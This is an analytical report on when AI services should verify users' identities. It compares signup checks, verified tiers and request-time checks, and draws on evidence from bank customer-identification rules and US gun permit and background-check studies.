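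### Excluded countries

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including Russia and China, which together have about 1.5 billion people. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that companies registered in an unsupported country cannot use Claude, and neither can their employees, even those who live in a supported country. Companies in which people or organisations from unsupported countries hold a controlling stake cannot use it either.

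Anthropic's reasons concern companies and governments more than individuals. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* argues that firms controlled from unsupported regions could copy its models' abilities and use them to compete with American and allied companies. Anthropic set the ownership limit at 50%.

The Russian passport holders who complained of bans in October 2026 said they were banned immediately after verifying their identity. One said he was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. He used Claude Code for work, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Meduza found similar complaints from Georgia and Armenia. One of these users published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" that he had violated its usage policy, without saying what he had done.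 Another said he could export his chats but his appeal had failed.

These are allegations. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that there is no independent evidence that nationality caused the bans and that nobody has authenticated the letter. Anthropic's regional policy doesn't mention citizenship. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them on 29 October. The company's help page says only that it may ban an account after verification for reasons including repeated violations of its rules, and that users can appeal.

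The bans have other possible explanations. Someone in Tbilisi who works remotely for a Moscow company would break Anthropic's rules whatever passport they held. Some of those affected may previously have used Claude from Russia through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Meduza found people who had passed verification with Chinese passports, which is some evidence against a general ban on citizens of unsupported countries. People who verified with a Russian passport without trouble would probably not post about it, so the complaints can't show how common the bans are.

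If Anthropic does treat a passport as evidence of where someone lives, it is using the wrong document. Meduza reports that the bans affected people who lived outside Russia but had no residency permit elsewhere. A visa or a lease would be better evidence of where they live, though neither would show who employs them.

### No professional record

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it turns away for lack of experience. The best available figure comes from *Asymmetry by Design*, which aimed to include tens of thousands of independent researchers. This gives a rough idea of how many people are at risk of being turned away.

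Anthropic's limits on individual applicants also apply to software maintainers and to "bug bounty hunters", who earn rewards for reporting flaws. But an approved company can give a beginner a seat, so two people with the same skills may get different tools because only one has an employer.

Identity checks can also exclude people by age. OpenAI will not approve an individual for its Daybreak programme if the check shows they are under 18. The limit is understandable because teenagers are more likely than adults to misuse such tools on impulse, but it also excludes a 17-year-old who reports flaws responsibly.

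The requirements could favor firms that already have Red Team Access. If those firms find most of the easy flaws first, a new firm will take longer to earn the credit that would help it qualify. The tiers are so new that this is only a possibility for now.

### Giving up

Field data on abandonment is scarce, and the largest example involves age checks. In January 2026 the games platform Roblox began requiring people to pass an age check, by face scan or ID, before they could chat. A month later, Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) reported that 45% of its 144 million daily users had completed the check. The share reached 51% by the end of March, according to heise online's *Roblox*, which also reported slower growth.

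Half of the users did not verify, but some of them never chat, so they had no reason to verify and could keep playing. Roblox also had no comparison group, so its growth might have slowed for other reasons. But the small rise after the first month suggests that most people who were willing to verify did so quickly. A service that imposed the same check on its whole product could not count on the others to verify later.

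Asking for more effort at signup may sometimes increase later use. *The Buy-In Effect* (Dykstra, O'Flaherty and Whillans, 2023) describes a field experiment with 27,227 people, run with Oregon's transport department. The researchers made signing up for a carpooling platform more laborious for some people and found evidence that this could increase later use, perhaps because the extra effort made people feel more committed. An AI service could hope for the same effect from an identity check at signup, but the check could expose users to passport theft, a risk that a longer carpooling form doesn't carry.

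Applications with several steps lose people at each one. An individual must meet OpenAI's plan, hardware-key and sign-in requirements for Daybreak before starting the identity check. If 90% of the remaining honest applicants completed each of the three requirements and then the identity check, only 66% would finish (0.9⁴). Because the identity check comes after the other requirements, people may also pay for a key before they learn that their ID won't pass.

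An AI service could measure how timing affects abandonment by randomly asking new users for ID either at signup or at their first flagged request. *Not Registered?* used a similar design in a randomised experiment at a US online retailer, which asked some shoppers to register at the start of a visit instead of at the end. The AI service should count how many users remain after three months and ask those who stopped whether they had no document, failed the check or didn't want to take it. The count alone would not distinguish people who refused on principle from people who had no passport.

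### What people lose at each moment

Someone who fails a signup check loses access to the whole service, including harmless uses such as translation or help with a job application. But they have not yet paid for anything or built their work around the product, and they may be able to switch to a competitor immediately. If every service had to check identity at signup, they would have no alternative.

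People shut out of a verified tier lose less. A biology student who can't join a cybersecurity programme can still use the ordinary model, and applicants usually find out they can't get access before they promise the work to a client. But the exclusion can last for years if they lack a required employer or track record.

A request-time check will probably harm the fewest people. The loss is small if the service only withholds one answer or reroutes the request, but much greater if it bans the whole account. If the subscriber in New Zealand described events accurately, he lost all access to Claude after he had come to depend on it for work, and would have been better off failing a check at signup. OpenAI says that members who lose their Daybreak approval keep their ChatGPT accounts and existing chats. A service that verifies identity late should limit what it takes away, unless it has evidence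 of serious misuse.

Users who pass an identity check can still be refused access, which can also stop their work. In August 2025, a customer wrote in the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that Persona had confirmed their documents but OpenAI still refused them access to its advanced models. They got no reason and no second attempt, and said their projects were "at a standstill". This is one person's account, though it resembles the earlier complaint from a user who passed the document check for Trusted Access.

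Later checks also affect users more unevenly. Suppose the identity software wrongly rejects 22% of one group and 11% of everyone else, and the classifier flags 10% of honest security professionals but 1% of other honest users.

| Honest user | Fails a signup check | Is flagged and then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Other work, lower rejection rate | 11% | 0.11% |
| Security work, lower rejection rate | 11% | 1.1% |
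| Other work, higher rejection rate | 22% | 0.22% |
| Security work, higher rejection rate | 22% | 2.2% |

The worst-off group is twice as likely as the best-off to fail a signup check, and 20 times as likely to fail a request-time check. Yet the worst-off group is only one-tenth as likely to fail the request-time check as the signup check. The later check is better for everyone in the table, but a company that looked only at the average would miss how much of the remaining harm falls on a few people. That disparity may also matter under discrimination law.

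### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to buy better software. Marmot wrongly rejected about a fifth as many people as Hedgehog, and users didn't have to do anything different. Fatima and colleagues conclude that buyers need to test products on different demographic groups. An AI service should also test them with documents from many countries and with cheap phones, and publish the results. Testing costs money and the results might embarrass the vendor, but they would show whether evidence supports a claim of fairness.

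Checking the details against a licensing agency's records can confirm that a card is genuine when it scans badly, but it doesn't help people without a licence. Fatima and colleagues also point out that these records aren't available everywhere. Accepting digital IDs would have similar limits. According to the World Bank, only about 32% of adults in surveyed countries with an online digital ID system have such an ID, ranging from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey. Most of them probably have a physical ID too, so accepting digital IDs would mainly help people whose cards are damaged, lost or hard to photograph.

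People with no government ID need a service to accept different evidence, such as a bank account or a letter from a university. Some banks offer limited accounts on similar terms. But attackers may choose the easiest route. If a forged letter works better than a forged passport, the stricter passport check protects very little. The service could reduce this risk by accepting weaker evidence for ordinary access and moderately risky work, but not for its most dangerous capabilities.

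Vouching would suit newcomers particularly well. An approved researcher could sponsor a student whose work they know, much as an employer already assigns seats, and the service could suspend both if the student misused the access. Sponsorship would let beginners start building the record that the higher tiers require. But it would also favour people with good connections, and dishonest sponsors could sell recommendations, so the service would need to limit how many people each sponsor could support.

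An in-person check helps people who struggle with the camera or whose document the software can't process, since a trained agent can examine the document and ask questions. AI companies have no branches, so they would have to pay a partner such as a post office or a notary. Users would have to travel and might miss work. That might be reasonable for a hospital's security team but not for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, and the option would be of little use in countries where the company has no partner.

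Human review is easier to offer for later checks because fewer people need it. Suppose a service has a million users, honest people fail at Marmot's rate, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of those failures. A signup check would then require about 17,500 hours of review, or roughly ten full-time staff for a year, while a request-time check would require about 175 hours. Reviewing dishonest applicants would add to both figures.

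Review only helps if the reviewer can change the result. OpenAI does not let support staff override a failed verification. This prevents an attacker from talking an employee into granting access, but it also leaves an honest applicant with an unusual document nobody to ask. NIST's trusted referees are one compromise, since they can decide such a case while ordinary support staff cannot.

To make an appeal usable, the service should tell the person which decision they are contesting and what evidence could change it. For example, the message "We could not confirm that you live in a supported country" gives a Russian engineer in Auckland something to answer and reveals little to an attacker. The service should also set a deadline for its reply. While the appeal is pending, the service could withhold only the risky capability and leave ordinary access in place. If it suspects serious misuse,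 it could at least let the person download their files.

A service can also let people verify before they need to. A freelancer who suspects that a future project will trigger a flag could find out early that their passport has expired or that the software can't read it, and renew it or find another way to verify before a client is waiting. Some people would hand over documents for a check they never need, so the service should delete the images once the person has passed.

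## What bank identity rules show about checking early or in stages

Banks have tried both early and staged identity checks, and they have much longer experience than AI companies with customers who lack documents. In the United States, a bank collects a customer's details before it opens an account and can verify them soon afterwards. India and Mexico have let people open accounts with very little identification, but capped the money in those accounts until the customer supplied more.

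### The US Customer Identification Program

The US rule implements section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counter-terrorism law. It requires each bank to have a written Customer Identification Program, according to the *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that combats financial crime.

eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* separates collecting information from verifying it. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number (a taxpayer number for Americans). It has a "reasonable time" after opening the account to verify the customer's identity, but the rule doesn't set a number of days.

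A customer could therefore open an account on Monday and still be unverified on Wednesday. The bank needs a procedure for deciding what such a customer may do in the meantime, when to close the account if verification fails, and when to report the customer to the authorities. For example, it might accept a deposit immediately but hold back large transfers.

Banks also have more ways to verify people than Anthropic or OpenAI currently offer. They can examine a passport or driving licence, compare the customer's details with a credit agency's records, or ask another bank for a reference. They must plan for customers who cannot show a current photo ID. They need only a "reasonable belief" that they know who each customer is.

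The bank must keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. For any document it relied on, it must record the type, number, and place and dates of issue, and keep that description for five years. The rule doesn't require a copy. A thief would get less from this record than from a scan with a photograph, though a name, birth date and taxpayer number would still be useful to the thief.

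Once an account is open, a neighbouring section of the regulations in the eCFR requires banks to monitor it for suspicious transactions and to update customer information according to risk. The banking model that supporters of signup checks cite therefore also relies heavily on later checks.

### India's limited accounts

Directions from India's central bank (Reserve Bank of India, 2025) let customers start with less identification if they accept tighter limits. ₹100,000 is roughly $1,000.

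| Account | What the customer provides | Limits on deposits | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small account | A photograph, plus a signature or thumbprint made in front of a bank officer | ₹100,000 paid in per year, ₹10,000 taken out per month, ₹50,000 balance | 12 months, or 24 if the customer has applied for an accepted ID |
| Remote account | A code sent to the phone linked to Aadhaar, India's national identity number | ₹200,000 paid in per year, ₹100,000 balance, counting all the customer's deposit accounts | Full identification within a year |
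| Fully identified account | Aadhaar or another accepted ID, plus a tax number or a substitute form | None of the above | Updates every two to ten years, depending on risk |

Suppose a farm worker without ID opens a small account. Before each transaction, the bank must check that it would keep her within the account's limits. She cannot receive money from abroad until the bank has fully identified her, and the bank must also establish her identity if it suspects money laundering. The account therefore starts with a light check, but requires a full check before a riskier service and also requires the bank to act on suspicious behaviour.

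If a payment takes her over the deposit or balance limit, the bank can still let her withdraw money within the monthly limit.

The caps would achieve little if one person could open many accounts. A customer who opens a remote account must declare that they have no other account of this kind and will not open another. The bank also marks the customer's record in a central registry, so other banks don't mistake the light check for a full one.

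Later checks can fall behind schedule. In June 2025, India's central bank found a large backlog of overdue updates to customers' details, including for accounts that receive government benefits. It let low-risk customers keep using their accounts until 30 June 2026 or for a year after the update fell due, whichever was later, according to Rediff's *RBI Eases KYC Deadline For Low-Risk Customers* (2025). Yadav (2026) reports in *RBI Re-KYC Alert For Bank Customers, Know How To Update Details* that camps to help people update their details were due to run until 31 December 2026.

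These were updates for existing customers, not first checks. Cutting people off from their benefits would also have been a harsh way to enforce a deadline. But an AI company might face similar pressure if millions of people depended on unverified accounts. It could avoid a backlog by requiring verification only when a user wants a particular capability, as India does for payments from abroad.

### International guidance on lighter checks

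The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, updated its guidance on financial inclusion in June 2025. It expects countries and banks to use lighter checks for low-risk customers and stricter checks for high-risk customers.

CGAP, an organisation that works on access to finance, reports in *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* that when two measures would both control a risk effectively, FATF advises that the less burdensome one is usually more appropriate. For AI services, this would favour checking identity before advanced access over checking everyone at signup, if both stopped the same misuse. But people who disagree about timing mostly disagree about whether the less burdensome check would stop it.

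FATF also now defines financial inclusion as the active use of suitable services, not just access to them. CGAP infers that countries may need to reconsider tiers that let people open accounts they can barely use. In India, for example, a worker who earned ₹15,000 a month would pass the small account's annual limit in the seventh month, and could withdraw no more than two-thirds of their wages each month.

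Some examples FATF collected show ways to identify people without ordinary documents. For instance, Swedish banks can confirm an asylum seeker's identity online with the country's migration agency.

Singapore offers limited accounts for a different reason. They are for customers whose identity the bank knows but who are at higher risk of misusing an account, such as people convicted of serious financial crimes. The accounts let them meet basic needs under closer monitoring. Similarly, OpenAI moved repeatedly flagged Codex accounts to a weaker model.

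### Whether lighter checks bring in more customers

Mexico has let banks check customers' identity in stages. People receiving income support could open basic accounts with minimal identification. For the next tier, they could give their name, birth date, gender and address remotely, and the bank would do a more thorough check within 24 months. The Atlanta Fed's *Overcoming KYC Banking Barriers* (2024) reports that people opened 9.1 million accounts within two years, in a country with about 90 million adults. Half were in the lowest tier, which had a maximum balance of $380.

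The lighter rules probably helped, since so many customers chose the lowest level. But the government was also paying income support into these accounts, which gave people a strong reason to open one. Some might have produced more documents if the bank had required them. The national effect was also limited. In 2017, 65% of Mexican adults still had no debit card, credit card or mobile money account, compared with 50% worldwide.

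International comparisons are consistent with this. *Innovative solutions to Know Your Customer (KYC) regulations in emerging markets*, from the mobile industry trade body GSMA, reports that countries with more proportionate identification rules tend to have more people using digital finance. The rules may not have caused the difference, because governments that relax identity checks may also encourage mobile payments in other ways. GSMA's members also have an interest in lighter rules.

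A plausible explanation from the Center for Global Development, a research institute whose staff wrote the paper for GSMA, is that efficient checks make poorer customers cheaper to serve and let them open accounts faster. But the institute considers electronic identity checks more promising in the long term than tiers. If a full check takes a minute and costs almost nothing, there is less reason to give someone a restricted account first. This would apply to AI services too, although a cheap check doesn't help someone who has no ID or doesn't want to give their name.

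Nearly 80% of adults worldwide now have an account, up from 50% in 2011, according to the World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025). About 1.3 billion adults still have none. For most of them, the main barrier is a lack of money, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025), so lighter identity checks alone would bring in only some of them.

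A stronger study would relax the rules in some randomly chosen districts before others and compare how many people in each group opened accounts and were still using them a year later.

### How much crime the system stops

The best-known estimate of how well the whole system works comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, which calculated in 2011 that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder through the financial system in 2009. The office thought that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the laundered money, and probably about 0.2%.

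The $1.6 trillion estimate is very uncertain because criminals don't report their income, but halving it would only raise the share seized from 0.2% to 0.4%. A more serious weakness is that the share seized leaves out deterrence. If a drug dealer keeps cash in a garage because no bank will take it, the system has made the crime less profitable without seizing anything.

The estimate also doesn't separate the effects of early and later checks. It combines opening checks, monitoring, police work and court orders in many countries. Opening checks might stop much less money than monitoring, or much more. Neither the 0.2% figure nor the existence of bank rules proves whether early checks work, so neither settles the case for or against signup checks for AI.

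### Mules and split payments

Money mules let other people move criminal money through their accounts, sometimes without understanding what they are doing. Fraudsters may recruit them by email or social media and offer a commission. A mule can pass the identity check at account opening with their real identity, as a straw user can on an AI service.

New rules in India let banks freeze suspicious money after it arrives. The central bank finalised them on 27 November 2026, and they take effect on 1 July 2027, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). They also cover payment banks, where they target "highly suspicious" transactions and accounts linked to money mules, online fraud and terrorist financing, according to Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026).

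A draft from September shows how such a freeze might work. A monitoring system would flag a suspicious transaction of ₹1,000 or more, and the bank would hold the money and tell the customer at once. The customer would have 20 days to explain, and the bank would decide within ten days of receiving the explanation. If the bank was still suspicious, it would send the case to the police. A hold would normally last no more than 60 days, and the bank would freeze a whole account only as a last resort. EconoTimes reports that the central bank changed the draft after consultation, so the final details may differ.

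Criminals can also keep each payment below the amount that triggers a check or a report, a practice called structuring. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a launderer may deposit $9,000 at a time.

The Reserve Bank of India requires banks to identify a customer without an account who makes a transaction of ₹50,000 or more, or several transactions that appear to be connected and together reach that amount. Splitting ₹120,000 into three payments of ₹40,000 should therefore still trigger a check if the bank notices the link, which is harder when three people make the payments at three different banks. When the Reserve Bank consolidated its money transfer rules in November 2026, it kept its transaction limits for cash transfers and also required additional authentication, according to Business Standard's *RBI consolidates money transfer rules, allows ₹50,000 cash NEFT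 transfers* (2026).

Caps make mules less useful even when the bank fails to detect them. A launderer would need at least 100 Indian small accounts to move ₹10 million in a year, because each can receive only ₹100,000 in that time. Recruiting 100 people costs money, and any of them might talk. A single account without a cap might move the same amount, so the full check has to compensate for the much larger sum at risk.

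### Dropping whole groups of customers

Banks sometimes refuse or close accounts for a whole category of customers instead of judging each customer individually, a practice regulators call de-risking. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border limited or did not offer accounts to customers considered high-risk for money laundering, because those customers drew heavier oversight.

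This can make business sense for the bank even if nearly all the customers are honest. Suppose a bank earns $50 a year from each account held by a small money-transfer shop, but expects to spend $60 per account on extra reviews and possible fines. The bank would save money by closing all of these accounts, so honest shops would lose theirs because of a cost that has little to do with their conduct.

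Banks don't always use lighter checks when governments permit them. International standards allow reduced identification for payments below $1,000 or €1,000, but CGAP says large banks don't use this exemption across borders because countries' rules differ and it is simpler to apply the stricter process to everyone.

FATF warns that exclusion can push people towards unregulated services, where nobody monitors them. Excluded AI users could similarly turn to resellers or open-weight models. An early check may make de-risking more tempting, because the company learns a customer's nationality before the customer has done anything. A company that can observe behaviour first has less excuse for judging people by nationality, though it could still ban everyone from a particular country after a late check.

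### What carries over to AI services

An AI company could separate the steps of an identity check as banks do, deciding in advance what an unverified user may do, what triggers a fuller check, and what happens if the user fails it.

Sharing checks between companies would be harder. A US bank can rely on another financial institution's check of the same customer, sparing the customer a repeat, if this is reasonable and the other institution is federally regulated and certifies its work every year under a contract. AI companies could sign similar contracts, but they have no banking regulator to supervise the checks, and a shared register of chatbot users would worry privacy advocates.

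Banks and AI companies differ most in what they can do after a mistake. If a bank notices a suspicious transfer in time, it can freeze whatever remains in the account and perhaps return it to the victim. An AI company can ban someone who has learned how to make a pathogen more contagious, but it cannot take back the answer. It can only delay an answer before the user sees it, so a pause for review is the nearest equivalent to India's debit hold.

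Card payments were already exempt from FATF's heavier requirements, but members declined to extend that exemption to instant payments at the meeting where FATF adopted its new guidance. CGAP says they were concerned because instant payments are fast and irrevocable. This is only one decision, and CGAP disagreed with it, but it is probably the closest banking parallel to a dangerous AI answer, which is also hard to take back.

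An AI service also has no good unit for limiting dangerous information. A bank can add up payments and compare the total with a limit. An AI service can count messages or words, but a short answer that fixes the one step a bomb-maker got wrong could do more harm than 10,000 pages of marketing copy. Lowering the cap would restrict harmless heavy users long before it stopped the bomb-maker.

Caps are useful against misuse that requires volume, such as spam, resale or copying a model's abilities. If each unverified account could send only 100 messages in total, the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude would have needed at least 160,000 accounts instead of about 24,000. Rented computing power is also easy to measure, so a cloud provider could rent small amounts to unidentified customers and verify those who want more.

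The evidence from banks supports the conclusion that an AI service can reasonably let people start before verifying them if it can keep the possible harm small in the meantime. A cap on use can limit the harm from ordinary chat and from misuse that depends on volume. If a single answer could cause serious harm, no useful cap would be low enough, and the service should finish the check before it unlocks the capability. The bank evidence doesn't show how many misusers a check at signup would stop compared with a later one.

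## What gun background checks show about permits and checks at the point of sale

American gun laws allow a more direct comparison of early and late checks than bank rules do. Federal law requires licensed gun dealers to check a buyer's record at the time of sale. Some states also make buyers get a permit from the police or another public authority first. Several states have introduced or repealed one of these rules, and researchers have studied what happened to gun deaths afterwards.

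### How the federal check works

The Brady Act of 1993 led to a national system of instant checks, known as NICS. According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), the buyer fills in a form, and the dealer sends the buyer's name and description to the FBI. NICS searches three databases, which cover criminal histories, warrants and protection orders, and other people the law bars from having guns. If there is a possible match, a reviewer decides whether the record belongs to the buyer and whether it rules out the sale. The FBI then tells the dealer to proceed with, delay or deny the sale.

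A background check normally takes minutes, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. If the check is still unresolved after three business days, the default-proceed rule lets the dealer hand over the gun. Since 2022, the wait can last up to ten business days for a buyer under 21 if an initial search suggests a disqualifying juvenile record. Some states set longer waits for everyone.

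Sometimes the FBI finds a disqualifying record after the buyer has taken the gun home. It then alerts ATF, the federal agency that enforces gun laws, which may try to retrieve the weapon. In 2023 the FBI sent ATF 3,139 denials that might have needed a retrieval, or 2.7% of its 116,587 denials. ATF passed 2,128 such cases to its field offices. These figures leave out barred buyers whose checks the FBI never finished, because it eventually deletes unresolved checks. The man who attacked a church in Charleston in 2015 got his gun through the default-proceed rule, according to the data site AI Analytics.

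### How many people are denied, and how many wrongly

The FBI system processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from a record 39.3 million in 2020, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026). The August 2026 total was 1.92 million, up 10% on a year earlier, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for August 2026* (2026). These totals include checks on people applying for concealed-carry permits and rechecks of people who already have them, according to SGB Media's *NSSF Adjusted NICS Background Checks Data Reveals Decreases*, so they are not counts of gun sales. Excluding those permit checks, the gun industry's trade association put the August figure at 1.12 million.

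The FBI and state agencies denied only 1.7% of applications in 2021, or about 371,000 of 22.4 million, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (2025).

Some people who fail a background check should have passed. The FBI received 22,615 challenges to its denials in 2023. It overturned 6,263 (28%), upheld 12,406 and had not resolved the rest by the end of the year. The overturned denials equal about 5% of all FBI denials that year, close to the share that NRA-ILA (2016), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, calculated for 2014. Gun Owners of America, another gun-rights group, points out in *FBI Admits It Is Often Wrong On Gun Related Background Check Denials* that only about a fifth of denied buyers appeal, so the true share of wrongful denials may be higher than 5%. But people who know they have a disqualifying conviction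 have little reason to appeal, so the share is probably lower than 28%.

The most common reason for overturning a denial, in 27% of cases, was that the original search had matched the buyer's name and description to a record that fingerprints showed was someone else's. Another 22% involved incomplete state records, and the FBI attributed only about 8% to its own staff's decisions. An AI service that screens names against outside lists could make similar mistakes and find it just as hard to correct records that somebody else keeps.

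People barred from buying a gun risk little by trying to buy one. ATF sent 9,009 denials to its field offices in 2023, and by the end of the year 14 had led to an indictment and five to a conviction. More may have followed later, but a buyer who fails the check can usually expect to avoid prosecution and can look for a gun elsewhere.

### Private sales and straw purchases

Federal law does not require a background check when a private individual sells a gun. Surveys suggest that 28–43% of guns come from sources other than licensed dealers (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026, *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*). Many states have passed "comprehensive" background check laws, which extend the check to private sales. Pennsylvania and Maryland, for instance, required handgun buyers to apply through a licensed dealer.

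These laws depend on private sellers obeying them. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies which found that the number of checks rose after such laws took effect in Delaware and Oregon, but not in Washington or Colorado. Opponents in Washington had held an "I will not comply" rally, and many county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce their state's law. If a law doesn't lead to more checks, it is unlikely to reduce gun deaths.

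Even if every buyer goes through a background check, it can miss a straw purchaser, who buys a gun for somebody else. The database search finds nothing because the buyer's own record is clean. The buyer has to lie on the form about who the gun is for, which is a crime, but the dealer may have no way of detecting the lie.

### What happened when states changed their laws

Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in October 1995. In *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015) estimated the law's effect using a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states whose homicide rate closely followed Connecticut's before the law. They used the mix's homicide rate after the law took effect to estimate what Connecticut's would have been without it. McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues used the same method over a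 longer period in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* and found a smaller effect.

Missouri had required handgun buyers to get a licence since 1921, but repealed the law in August 2007. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, compared Missouri with the eight states on its border. Missouri's gun homicide rate rose by 1.4 per 100,000 people, from 4.7 in 1999–2007 to 6.1 in 2008–2016. The researchers worried that the recession, which began at about the same time, might have affected violent states differently from peaceful ones. They therefore split the neighbours into two groups:

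- In the three neighbours that had started with higher rates than Missouri, the average rose by only 0.1, which suggests that the repeal added about 1.3.
- In the five that had started with lower rates, it rose by 0.5, which suggests that the repeal added about 0.9.

If the recession's effect increased or decreased steadily with a state's initial level of violence, the true effect should lie between these two estimates.

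California, which introduced comprehensive background checks without a permit requirement in 1991, is the best-known case of that approach. Degli Esposti and colleagues describe a study that compared California with a mixture drawn from 32 other states. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) covers changes in both background check and permit laws across 48 states.

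| Study | Law | Period | Gun homicides | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | Connecticut adopts permits | 1984–2005 | 40% lower | Tested against states with no new law |
| McCourt and colleagues | Connecticut adopts permits | 1985–2017 | 28% lower | As above |
| Hasegawa and colleagues | Missouri repeals permits | 1999–2016 | 17–27% higher | 11–35% higher |
| McCourt and colleagues | Missouri repeals permits | 1985–2017 | 47% higher | Tested against states with no repeal |
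| California study, in Degli Esposti and colleagues | Comprehensive checks, no permit | 1981–2000 | No significant change | Tested against states with no new law |
| Siegel | Permits for all guns | 1976–2022 | 18% lower | 2–32% lower |
| Siegel | Comprehensive checks, no permit | 1976–2022 | 4% higher | 5% lower to 14% higher |

The tests against other states measure how often an equally large change appears where the law did not change. When Hasegawa and colleagues pretended that other states had repealed a permit law in 2007, only two of 38 states showed a larger rise than Missouri when compared with less violent neighbours, and only one of 37 did when compared with more violent neighbours.

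At the same time as the repeal, Missouri adopted a "stand your ground" law, which broadens the right to use force in self-defence. This could have contributed to the rise. But 16 other states adopted such laws within a few years, and only one of them showed a larger increase than Missouri in either comparison.

McCourt and colleagues' estimate of a 47% rise in Missouri's gun homicides needs more caution, because they also found an 18% rise in homicides without guns. Repealing a gun permit should have little effect on stabbings, so something else may have been making Missouri more violent. Dividing the rise in gun homicides by the rise in other homicides (1.473 / 1.181) leaves an increase of about 25%, which falls within Hasegawa and colleagues' estimates. This assumes that the other cause affected both kinds of homicide equally, but 25% seems more believable than 47%.

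Siegel's results favour permits, though less decisively than the two averages suggest. The ranges for permits and comprehensive checks overlap slightly, so both kinds of law could have reduced gun homicides by, for example, 3%. States that adopted permits also started with substantially lower gun homicide rates, and Siegel does not claim to have shown that permits caused the difference. It is reassuring that permits had no clear association with non-gun homicides. The classification of states is also awkward, because California supplies the main evidence that comprehensive checks fail without a permit, yet Siegel counts it as a permit state by 2022.

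Charbonneau and colleagues studied robberies and assaults with guns in five states that had introduced comprehensive background checks. They found no clear change, but this doesn't prove that the checks don't work. For robberies, their estimate ranged from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more per 100,000 people. Since the average was roughly 30 per 100,000, the study could have missed a fall of nearly a third.

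RAND, a research organisation, has spent a decade grading such studies. In its final edition, which covers 207 of them, RAND (2026) reports "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce homicides. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) had also found moderate evidence, its second-highest grade, that checks on private sales reduce total homicides. That finding may partly reflect the effect of permits, because, as Siegel notes, earlier research made little distinction between the two kinds of law. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* goes further than RAND and calls the evidence for permits strong.

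Most of the detailed evidence on permits comes from two states, but researchers have begun to add others. For example, *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide* (Oliphant, Crifasi and colleagues, 2025) also covers Maryland, which adopted a licensing law, and Michigan, which partly repealed one.

### Why permits may work better

A permit usually involves a more thorough check than one at the point of sale. In Missouri, buyers had to apply in person to the local sheriff, according to slides by gun-policy researcher Webster (2022). Siegel suggests that meeting law enforcement may matter, and that permit checks also search state databases, where lesser offences such as stalking and domestic violence misdemeanours are easier to find. Some states take fingerprints, which would prevent many of the mistaken matches that the FBI later has to correct and make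 it harder to buy a gun with someone else's ID.

Having to apply for a permit in person might put off straw purchasers, who may be less willing to visit a sheriff for a friend than to lie to a shop assistant. The delay might also stop some people from buying a gun in anger. A permit can cover private sales more simply than a dealer check, because the seller only has to ask to see it.

Permits also change what happens when a check is delayed. A buyer can usually get the gun if the FBI takes too long over a dealer's check, but has to wait if the police take too long over a permit.

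These differences involve more than timing, since a state could also take fingerprints in the shop, search its own records there and forbid the sale until it had an answer. No state in these studies changed only the timing. Connecticut's law, for example, also required safety training and raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need to compare states that asked for the same evidence, searched the same records and treated delays the same way, but checked buyers at different moments.

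Missouri's law gives some reason to doubt that the timing of the check was the main cause. The licence was valid for only 30 days, so the sheriff's check came at most a month before the purchase, and perhaps only a day or two before. The visit to the sheriff, or the coverage of private sales, seems more likely to have been the main cause.

Timing may still matter indirectly, because some checks are easier to do in advance. Most customers wouldn't wait in a shop for a week while an official searched old court files, but they might accept a week's wait for a permit. Verified tiers at AI companies also allow time for slower checks.

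### Who bears the burden of a permit

The studies above measure deaths and crimes, not how many eligible people gave up on getting a permit or whether the police refused some groups more often than others. There is much less evidence on these burdens than on homicides, so it is hard to say how large they are.

The costs probably fall most heavily on people with low incomes. Suppose a permit costs $50 and applying takes half a day of unpaid leave, worth another $60. That adds 37% to the cost of a $300 pistol but only 7% to that of a $1,500 one. Someone without a car, or with a job that doesn't allow time off, might not be able to apply.

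Race could affect who gets a permit or passes a check in at least two ways. An official with discretion might treat Black applicants more harshly, and a search of criminal records carries over any bias in past arrests and convictions. Siegel includes the share of Black residents only to separate the effect of the laws from other influences on homicide, so the analysis doesn't measure who got a permit.

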